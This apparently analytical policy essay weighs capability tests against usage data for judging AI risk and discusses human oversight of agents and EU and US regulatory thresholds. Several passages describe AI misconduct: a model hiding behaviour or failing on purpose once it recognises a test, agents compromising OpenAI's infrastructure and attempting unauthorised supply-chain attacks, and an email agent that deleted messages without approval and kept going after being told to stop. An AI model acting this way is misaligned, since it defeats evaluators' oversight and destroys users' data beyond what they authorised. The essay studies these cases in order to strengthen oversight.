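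In the week after the restriction, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but a 17% rise for other models made up about 85% of the loss. A rule that covers only the most capable models may therefore move activity to other models instead of reducing it. That is still an improvement if the other models are less dangerous.

The most basic of the three main objections to relying on tests is that they miss abilities. A test records what a model did with particular tools, instructions and a budget, and somebody else may find a better way to use it. The problem may be growing, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

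Another objection is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of ordinary sessions but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 95% of tests. In 1,000 test sessions, evaluators would expect to see one violation instead of 20, and might conclude that the model was 20 times safer than it is.

A model that recognizes a test distorts the results less when the test measures ability, because it can't pretend to break into a network. It could only hide the ability by failing on purpose. A pass is therefore strong evidence that a model can do something, and a failure is weaker evidence that it can't.

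The remaining objection is that even a very capable model can't help a thief who has no access to it. But limiting access to a few vetted organisations may protect people for only a few months. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber abilities. Its later tests found a smaller gap, although AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

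### A simulated company network

AISI's hacking tests show how much a capability test can reveal and how quickly it can go out of date. The institute has models try to break into simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts.

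The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. The median times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
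|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". A regulator's risk assessment based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been badly out of date as soon as the model's successor arrived.

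In the formula's terms, AISI measured the failure rate for one kind of misuse, with full access and nobody there to catch the attack. The results therefore don't show how likely it is that a member of the public could break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Safeguards should reduce the number of successful requests, and defenders should catch some of the remaining attacks, but this test measured neither effect.

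Twelve successes in a row also leave some uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed all 12 times in about one of every 20 such tests. Zero Energy is also a single simulated network, while OpenAI's Critical level refers to many real ones. AISI says the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach that level. That seems reasonable, though a test with active defenders would be more convincing.

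For deliberate misuse, AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is still much better evidence than any usage log could have been. AISI tested the model before its release, when only a small group had used it. At a median cost of $168, an attacker wouldn't need to use it often to succeed.

### The case for measuring use

The argument for judging risk by use starts from the fact that a model does no harm until somebody runs it. If n_t is zero for every task, the expected harm is also zero, however capable the model is. "Use" has to include use by the developer's own staff, or the argument fails for every model still in the laboratory.

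Its supporters can also point to uses that no developer planned for, such as the many questions about government services in Google's data. Iscenko and colleagues found that nearly half of medical, legal, financial and government consultations took place outside normal business hours. Someone who asks about a medicine at midnight can't easily ring the surgery to check the answer, so an error is more likely to do harm. A test of medical knowledge would not have shown when people ask or whom else they could have asked.

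Finally, people may rely on a system more as they give it more kinds of task. An office that uses one assistant for 300 different tasks has more to lose from an outage than an office that uses it for three. This is the best argument for using breadth itself as a measure of risk, because it concerns the variety of tasks and not just their volume. It works well for dependence across society but is less convincing for individuals, since a person can rely heavily on a system for one thing.

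A serious weakness of logs as a warning system is that outsiders get the data late. Google published its figures on 23 July 2026, three months after the two weeks in April they cover. The provider's staff can look much sooner, but a regulator who waits for published studies will be studying an earlier product.

Logs also omit rare requests, which privacy thresholds remove, and whatever people do with open-weight models. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to use a model whose requests aren't logged.

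Even a complete and immediate log would supply only some of the formula's inputs. Iscenko and colleagues point out that their data don't show whether a user achieved anything, and a completed conversation looks much the same whether the advice was sound or dangerous.

### Real attacks with cheap models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the centre had seen attackers combine AI agent software, which security teams had originally designed to test their own defences, with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. One of these tools was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

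The agents exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC said that their tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability" and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were simply faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. They were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change.

This case suggests that watching only the most able models is not enough. The increase came from a larger number of ordinary attempts, and attackers didn't need a model that could break into Zero Energy. But ability still mattered, because the cheap models had to be good enough to run the tools. Once models that anyone can download reach that level, the amount of harm depends more on price and availability than on further progress by the leading companies. So a regulator who tests for dangerous abilities should test the best model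 that anyone can download, as well as the best model that exists.

Usage logs would have helped even less. Nobody collects logs from the open models, and a provider that found suspicious requests from a reseller's account might not be able to tell who sent them. The warning came from the organisations that were attacked.

That warning also came late. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Capability tests had provided a much earlier warning, with AISI reporting a model completing The Last Ones in April.

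### A narrow product with severe harms

Users of Character.AI create chatbot characters, then talk and role-play with them. In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had abused her son and caused his death. More families then sued. Harrison Dupré (2026), writing for the news site Futurism, reports that the company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed amount. The settlements did not establish how far the chatbots caused the deaths.

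Character.AI would rank far below an office assistant by breadth of use. Some users treated its characters as therapists and others as friends, but almost all the use was conversation. The product would not have stood out in tests of ability either, and a chatbot doesn't need to be good at mathematics or hacking to harm a child who confides in it.

The other factors in the formula explain the risk much better. The harm was as severe as it can be, and the conversations were private, so a parent or teacher had little chance of noticing a problem. The product also had about 21 million users, including at least 2.1 million minors. With that many users, a product that severely harmed one in a million would harm 21 people. A test with 10,000 simulated users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a case.

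This is a reason to study how people use a system, but not to measure the breadth of that use. Harrison Dupré writes that the founders spoke openly about letting users decide what the service was for and the emotional bonds many users had formed with its characters. The founders would have learned nothing new by counting tasks. They would have learned more from the users' ages, the hours each user spent talking, and what the chatbots wrote to people in distress.

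Testers can check some of this without logs. Two consumer groups tried the service and found a character posing as a therapist that promised to keep everything private. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, takes the example from a legal notice by dozens of state attorneys general. The test was useful because the testers chose a situation in which they knew people used the product.

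### Research agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers give agents a lot of work within a single field. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures the company published in November. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Without human intervention, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

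The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the improvement since March may reflect better choices about what to delegate.

These agents fail often, but most failures probably do little harm beyond wasting time, because the users are experts who can recognise bad code and have good reason to test it. People also often correct the agents. OpenAI's September report found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

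In the most serious known failure, agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. After discovering this, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training models on 20 July 2026, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. Neither the agents' average success rate nor the range of their tasks indicates that such an event could happen. The agents worked only on AI research, and did very little of the high-level planning even there, so they would look far less worrying than the office assistant if judged by breadth of use.

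Published usage data would not have helped, because they leave out use by AI companies' own staff. The company's internal records would have been much more useful if someone had checked them for unauthorised actions and not just counted tasks.

Tests could help too, if they measured what agents tend to do as well as what they can do. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will later install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If a new model were twice as likely as the old one to attempt an attack and three times as likely to succeed, the expected harm per use would be six times as high. A test of ability alone would detect only the threefold increase, while a test of behaviour could also detect the twofold increase in attempts, unless the model detected the simulation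 and attempted fewer attacks in it.

### Counting incidents and uses

Comparing both measures with records of actual harm would be the obvious way to settle which better tracks risk. Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents. For example, an entry in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository, quoted by Jones, describes predatory behaviour by Character.AI's chatbots towards users posing as minors.

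A list of incidents can't show which uses are dangerous unless researchers also know how many uses there were. Suppose a database contains 30 incidents involving tax advice and three involving drug doses, and people asked for tax advice three million times and for drug doses 3,000 times. The rate is then one incident in 100,000 requests for tax advice and one in 1,000 for drug doses. Each request about a dose was 100 times as likely to lead to an incident, even though tax advice had ten times as many incidents.

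Usage studies are hard to link to incident reports because they count conversations by task, while an incident report may include only the product and the injury. Both would have to cover the same product, period and list of tasks. Researchers would also need to know how many incidents go unreported, which probably varies with the kind of harm. A family is likely to learn that a relative has died, but a tenant who loses a deposit because of bad legal advice may never find out that the advice was wrong. If hackers' agents became harder to detect, reported attacks could fall while the harm increased.

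Privacy is another obstacle. Character.AI held chat logs, locations and risk scores for its users, and those records might show which conversations came before harm. They are also among the most sensitive records a company can hold, and the attorneys general objected when Character.AI put them up for sale in its bankruptcy. A trusted body could perhaps match the records with incident reports and publish only the rates, but it would still need a clear legal basis and strict limits on access.

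With such data, researchers could compare products with similar numbers of uses and similar proportions of high-severity tasks, then check whether the broader products have more incidents per million uses. If they do, breadth itself adds to risk, perhaps because people check unfamiliar work less carefully. If accounting for severity removes the difference, broad products are riskier only because they are more likely to include a few dangerous tasks, and a regulator would do better to look for those tasks directly.

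## What delegated work needs human oversight

Knowing which tasks are dangerous doesn't settle how closely people need to supervise them. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent had followed this procedure for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait seems to have dropped out of the model's working memory as it condensed all the mail. The agent started deleting messages and kept going when she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

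Small changes to this case would have reduced the oversight the agent needed. If it could only have listed messages, nothing would have happened until Yue acted on the list. If it had moved them to a folder that kept them for 30 days, she could have restored them. If they had all been old newsletters, losing them would hardly have mattered. But the agent would have needed more oversight if the inbox had belonged to a colleague, because Yue might not have known that it was deleting the wrong messages.

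The need for oversight depends on how much the system decides without a person, how serious and reversible the results are, and whether the person in charge could spot an error. That person also needs a way to stop the system, which Yue didn't have on her phone.

In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide for software developers, Yoon (2026) reduces the decision to whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. An agent can run by itself if both are true, and should only assist if neither is. In mixed cases, Yoon allows more autonomy for work that is easy to check but hard to undo than for work that is hard to check but easy to undo. That order suits code, because tests can catch a fault before release. It doesn't suit email, where a missing message is easy to notice but only after the agent has deleted it, so the check has to come before any step that can't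 be undone.

Yoon also argues that which work needs human oversight doesn't depend on how good the model is. This goes too far, because a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts needs less checking than one that fails once in ten. But current agents are far from reliable enough to work without oversight. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

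People may not weigh risk when they choose what to delegate. In a 2019 survey by Lubars and Tan, people wanted to hand over more of a task when they trusted the AI more, but the risk they saw in the task had no statistically significant relation to their choice. If that is still true, people will delegate some risky tasks as readily as safe ones.

### Whether a reviewer would notice

Having a person approve an agent's work can add little oversight. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts who specialise in causal inference. Each analysed a dataset with Claude Code and recommended whether to continue a policy.

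The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour each time, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

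The trial shows that an expert's sign-off may add little independent judgement. Suppose 100 analysts working alone would split evenly on a question. If they all used an agent that favoured one option, about 86 would choose it, and anyone who counted their reports as 100 separate opinions would be badly misled. Both options in the trial were defensible, so it doesn't show that experts would accept an agent's mistakes.

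Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI also erodes the skills reviewers need. They write that developers tell users to double-check the output but give them almost no means of doing so. They want developers to build in support for critical judgement and employers to adopt practices that maintain people's skills. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, people who delegated more were as likely as others to say they were learning more with AI, which is some evidence against the erosion of skills. But the survey relies on people's own assessments, and a programmer who no longer debugs by hand may not notice getting worse at it.

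### What breadth adds

A broad range of delegated work is harder to review when one person delegates tasks from fields they don't know. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much expertise matters. Claude rated each Claude Code user's expertise in the task, and Anthropic compared sessions of similar kinds and value. Novices achieved success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

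These figures measure success, not how often users caught errors. Claude also judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice.

Occupation mattered much less. People outside software reached the same standard in 26% of sessions, compared with 30% for people in software jobs. A lawyer who knows which clauses a contract must contain can supervise a program that looks for missing ones, even if they couldn't write the program themselves. Employers should therefore choose reviewers who know what a correct result looks like, whatever their job titles.

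Breadth makes an agent harder to test. If an agent gets one kind of task wrong 5% of the time, a tester has to check 59 results to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Checking 300 kinds of task this way takes 17,700 checks, and for the rarest tasks there may not be 59 results to check. No practical set of tests can cover a broad agent completely, so someone has to decide which untested tasks it may do.

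### How far people delegate

Anthropic introduced a measure of autonomy in its January 2026 report and by June was scoring conversations from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Calculations, translations and answers to questions score lowest, because the request largely determines the result. Apps, websites, games and presentations score highest, because Claude has to choose among many possible designs.

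Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, taken together. About a third of the difference comes from people making different things with Claude Code, and the rest comes from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. For example, producing a blog post takes a median of 13 rounds of messages in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

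A measure of breadth would count the blog post as the same task in chat and in Claude Code, leaving out the chat user's 12 additional chances to correct the draft. The Claude Code user may still read the post carefully before publishing it, but the logs don't record that. The gap between ordinary chat and an agent is probably wider than 0.37 points, since Cowork is itself an agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

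People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes, plausibly, that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Working without step-by-step approval could be riskier in law or medicine, where nobody can run a quick test to check the work.

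Claude also stops to ask for clarification. It does this more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when the model recognises that it is unsure, but Yue's agent carried on without asking.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its API. About 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People were less involved in complex work (67% of actions) than in the simplest work (87%).

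Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions to research, write and send an email to a customer, and only the sending is irreversible. Then 2% of its actions are irreversible, but 100% of these tasks include an irreversible action.

### Longer jobs and more agents

OpenAI's data on its Codex agent show people delegating larger pieces of work. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share with a request of more than one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period.

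Some of this growth could come from people using Codex more often. If 1% of requests exceed eight hours, someone who makes two requests in a month has about a 2% chance of making at least one that long, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Even so, many more people now have a large piece of delegated work to check.

More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Inside OpenAI, nearly 29% of users ran five or more. Recently, the top 1% of users on OpenAI's staff each had agents running for a combined total of about 71 hours a day or more. If one of them spent an eight-hour day only checking that work, they would have less than seven minutes for each hour of agent work.

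Most of the work is still in software. For all groups of users, the most common categories were engineering operations, writing code, understanding existing code, managing applications and checking code. OpenAI's own staff also used Codex more for research and business processes. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also reports that over a quarter of the Codex work done by its staff in business functions was engineering or coding, so some of those people may be approving code they can't read.

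A survey of 1,100 technology workers by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow found that their use of agents had risen sharply in a year, but most organisations still limited what agents could do alone (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*).

### Tools that let agents act

What an agent can do without a person also depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* sorts 177,000 tools into those that read information, those that analyse it and those that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

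General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. These tools are harder to supervise than narrow ones. An employer can block a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency, or cap how much it transfers. A browser tool can download either a file the agent needs or malware, so a sensible rule has to consider what the agent is doing with it. People would soon find it unbearable to approve every click.

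Downloads are a rough guide to use because they count installations, mostly by developers, and don't show whether an agent ever used the tool. Most tools for making changes supported work with moderate stakes. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Payments are the main exception, and the number of published software packages that let agents make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

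### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak and passive, and AlphaGo is highly capable but only at Go. Systems with two of these properties, such as self-driving cars, need more care. A system with all three could replace people entirely, and Aguirre thinks people could not control it if it surpassed them.

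The idea is attractive because people keep some means of control over a system that lacks any one of the three properties. They can predict what a narrow system will be used for, decide whether to act on what a passive system produces, and outwit or stop a weak one. Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties liable for harm even when they weren't at fault, and would apply lighter rules to systems that demonstrably lack one.

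One objection is that a system can be extremely dangerous without combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre concedes that an expert virology system might deserve stricter regulation even if it were narrow and passive.

The properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre accepts that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Anthropic's scores support this. Even among conversations that used its Sonnet models, those in Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher on autonomy than those in chat and Cowork. A developer could truthfully describe a model as passive in one product while a customer runs it as an agent in another.

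Finally, Yue's agent did damage even though it was far from having all three properties at their highest levels. Aguirre could fairly reply that his essay is about threats to civilisation, not lost email. His test is better suited to deciding which systems nobody should build than to deciding which office work needs human review.

### A grid of breadth and autonomy

Combining autonomy with breadth of use is more useful for everyday oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat autonomy and generality as separate dimensions of an agent. The grid below sorts four typical products by autonomy and breadth of use.

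| | A person directs or acts on each result | The system takes most steps alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Few kinds of task** | Translation service | Trading agent |
| **Many kinds of task** | Chat assistant | General office agent |

When an AI system works with more autonomy, people have to set limits before the work starts, because they won't see each step. A broader range of tasks also requires more kinds of reviewer. Neither autonomy nor breadth measures how much harm a mistake would do, so the same product can need very different oversight in two workplaces.

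A translation service does only one kind of task, so thorough testing is practical, and a bilingual reviewer can check a sample of the results. But most customers can't read one of the two languages, so they can't spot errors. A restaurant can accept that risk for its menu, but a hospital should have a qualified translator check every surgical consent form, even though the service is narrow and has little autonomy.

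A chat assistant's user decides what to do with each answer and is often the only reviewer. Nobody can assign a specialist to every conversation, so the provider should concentrate its testing on subjects where a wrong answer could do serious harm. The assistant should tell anyone who asks about their medicines to consult a pharmacist before changing a dose.

In Anthropic's study of agents' actions, automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and an average can hide a few very large ones. A person can't approve hundreds of trades an hour, but a specialist can test the agent on past prices and set limits in advance. Suppose a fault loses $50 on each trade and the agent makes 200 trades an hour. Someone who checks every four hours could lose $40,000 before noticing, while software that halts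 trading at a loss of $5,000 would stop the agent after half an hour. That limit should be set outside the model, because an agent can lose an instruction, as Yue's agent apparently did.

A general office agent needs the most oversight, because it acts alone on work that no single reviewer understands. The employer using it should decide how much it may do alone for each kind of task. It could read files and write drafts freely but need approval before it sends, deletes or signs anything or makes a payment. The approval should come from someone who knows the subject, such as a payroll clerk for wages or a lawyer for a lease.

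Requiring human approval for every action an AI agent takes would be a mistake. Anthropic argues that such a rule would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, reviewers who only have to approve the irreversible ones would get four requests a day, few enough to read properly. If they had to approve all 500, they would probably start clicking "yes" without looking.

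Approvals won't catch everything, because even a reversible mistake can do lasting harm if nobody notices it. A wrong formula in a budget takes seconds to correct, but managers may rely on the budget for six months before anyone finds the error. Specialists should also check samples of finished work and review each new kind of task closely until they have seen enough of it. Everyone who supervises the agent also needs a stop button that works from a phone.

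## How laws decide which systems count as general

Unlike an employer, who can decide task by task how closely to watch an agent, lawmakers have to decide in advance which systems their rules cover. A company's lawyers must also be able to check whether a given system is covered. Most lawmakers have described generality as the range of tasks a system can do, but have then measured it by something easier to count.

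### The European definition

The European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. Under Article 3(63), such a model must show "significant generality" and be able to do many different kinds of task well, however the provider puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

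The definition doesn't specify how many kinds of task a model must do, or how well. While the Act was still a draft, Uuk and colleagues assessed four ways to settle this.

A regulator could measure generality by quantity, counting the tasks a system can do. Uuk and colleagues discuss Nicolas Moës's 2022 proposal for a threshold of about ten tasks from an official EU list. No such list existed, and overlapping entries would make the threshold almost meaningless. A program that translates English into ten languages would meet the threshold if the list had a separate entry for each pair of languages, but it would be credited with only one task if the list had a single entry for translation. Somebody would also have to keep adding new tasks to the list.

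A regulator could classify a system as general if it performs well on benchmarks. Moës preferred this approach, with a minimum score on an EU test of generality. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers could avoid regulation by deliberately failing the test or by keeping a system below a threshold number of tasks.

Under the adaptability approach, a system's generality depends on how easily it learns new tasks. The game AI Dungeon used the language model GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found prompts that made the model do other things. A rule based on the game's stated purpose would not have covered those other uses.

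Some abilities emerge only when developers train a larger model or train it for longer. A model that gains abilities this way is probably general, but a regulator can't conclude that a model is narrow just because nobody has seen it gain new abilities yet.

Uuk and colleagues suggest that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes any one of the four thresholds, although they think the approaches work best together. Companies needed a clearer definition than the draft gave. In a survey the paper cites, 45% of EU start-ups believed their systems were general-purpose and another 13% weren't sure.

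### Why the Commission counts computation

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, chose a simpler test. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose, as a first indication, if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

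The Commission considered a precise list of tasks "not feasible" because these models have so many uses. Training computation has the practical advantage of being a single number that a provider can estimate before anyone has used the model. A common rule of thumb is:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. By this rule, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

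The Commission calls computation "an imperfect proxy" for generality and allows exceptions in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the threshold but isn't general-purpose, because it does only one kind of work. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Computation is therefore enough to classify only the easy cases. The rest require a judgement about the model's range of tasks, and the Commission doesn't specify how many tasks are enough.

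The threshold reflects a choice about whom to regulate. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, says the draft used 10²². The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative, since academics and other non-commercial groups had trained them for research. That is a sensible reason to exempt those groups, but it has nothing to do with how many tasks their models could do. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had still identified at least 201 models above the higher threshold and another 126 that might be.

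Evaluators can test generality directly, but this takes far more work. In a 2025 study for the Commission, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing four broad abilities: attention and search, understanding and expression, learning and abstraction, and reasoning with logic and numbers. An evaluator first rates how much of each ability every test question demands. A model's level in an ability is the demand at which it answers half the questions correctly. The evaluator then combines the four levels to decide whether the model counts as general.

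Burden and colleagues suggest defining each level by the share of people who could answer its questions, such as one in 1,000 for level 3 and one in 100,000 for level 5. Confirming level 5 directly would mean testing around 100,000 people. The researchers also leave the pass mark to policymakers. The Commission preferred a multiplication, which is easier to carry out.

### Systemic risk and the number of users

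The AI Act has a second category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model is in this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, but can argue that its model doesn't have such capabilities.

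In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months. The threshold dates from 2023 and was meant for the few most advanced models, but it becomes less selective as training runs grow. One study in the Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes comparing models' benchmark results instead, which would keep the test tied to what the best models can do.

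The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that cover both ability and use. One criterion is generality of ability, meaning how many tasks a model can do without further training and how well it learns new ones. Another is the model's reach. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market if the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is also a criterion.

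Reach measures how many users a model has, regardless of how many kinds of task they give it. If 10,000 restaurants register to use a general-purpose model and use it only to translate menus, the model meets the threshold with one kind of task. If another model is used only by a single hospital group, for 300 kinds of task, it has one business user.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) worked out how the Commission could measure a model's reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with it. They assume that nobody can know what those people use the model for. Companies that give enough people access to models would report each model's monthly users, and the regulator would add up the reported numbers.

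Counting users suits the harm Röttger and colleagues have in mind, which is bias. If a model slightly favours one side of a political question, the effect on society depends mainly on how many people ask it. They think such harms are less severe than those from the most capable models but are almost certainly happening already. They leave out models in critical settings such as hospitals, where the kind of task matters more than the number of users.

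In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act but left the definition of a general-purpose model, the 10²⁵ threshold and Annex XIII unchanged. The amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems that are part of very large online platforms, partly because of their reach. A platform counts as very large when it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so this rule also depends on the number of users.

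Clearer rules on reach may take a while. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review the computation threshold this year but had given lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

A separate part of the Act regulates systems by their intended use, so software for hiring or education can count as high-risk however narrow it is. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complained in 2025 that the Act restricted some specialised systems more than general ones, which they compared to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on eyes. For now, the timetable favours the specialised systems. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026, while White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives December 2027 as the new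 date for most duties on stand-alone high-risk systems.

### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also starts with generality, covering models trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. But its main duties apply only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and the heaviest apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses both computation and revenue as criteria. Illinois's SB 315 likewise focuses on large developers of the most advanced models.

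Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts and roughly indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. A start-up that has raised $2 billion and earned $100 million could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the heaviest duties.

In June 2026, the federal government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, without applying any general threshold. Fable 5 had only just been released to the public, so officials could have learned very little from usage logs about how broadly people used it. An order of this kind can take effect within days, but other developers can't tell from it whether their own models will be restricted next. The June order also stopped harmless uses along with dangerous ones, because Anthropic complied by taking the models offline for everyone.

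| Rule | What it is meant to identify | What someone counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | A model able to do a wide range of tasks | More than 10²³ training operations, and the type of output |
| EU, systemic risk by presumption | Capabilities matching the most advanced models | More than 10²⁵ training operations |
| EU, systemic risk by designation | Equivalent capabilities or impact | Several criteria, including tasks a model can do and 10,000 business users |
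| California's SB 53 | Advanced models designed for general output | More than 10²⁶ training operations, and revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| US order of June 2026 | Particular models from one company | Nothing |

None of these rules depends on the variety of tasks people actually give a system.

### A rule based on breadth of use

A legislature could, for example, require extra testing and incident reports for any assistant to which people delegate at least 100 of O*NET's 332 intermediate activities in a quarter. An activity would count only if at least 1,000 people delegated it.

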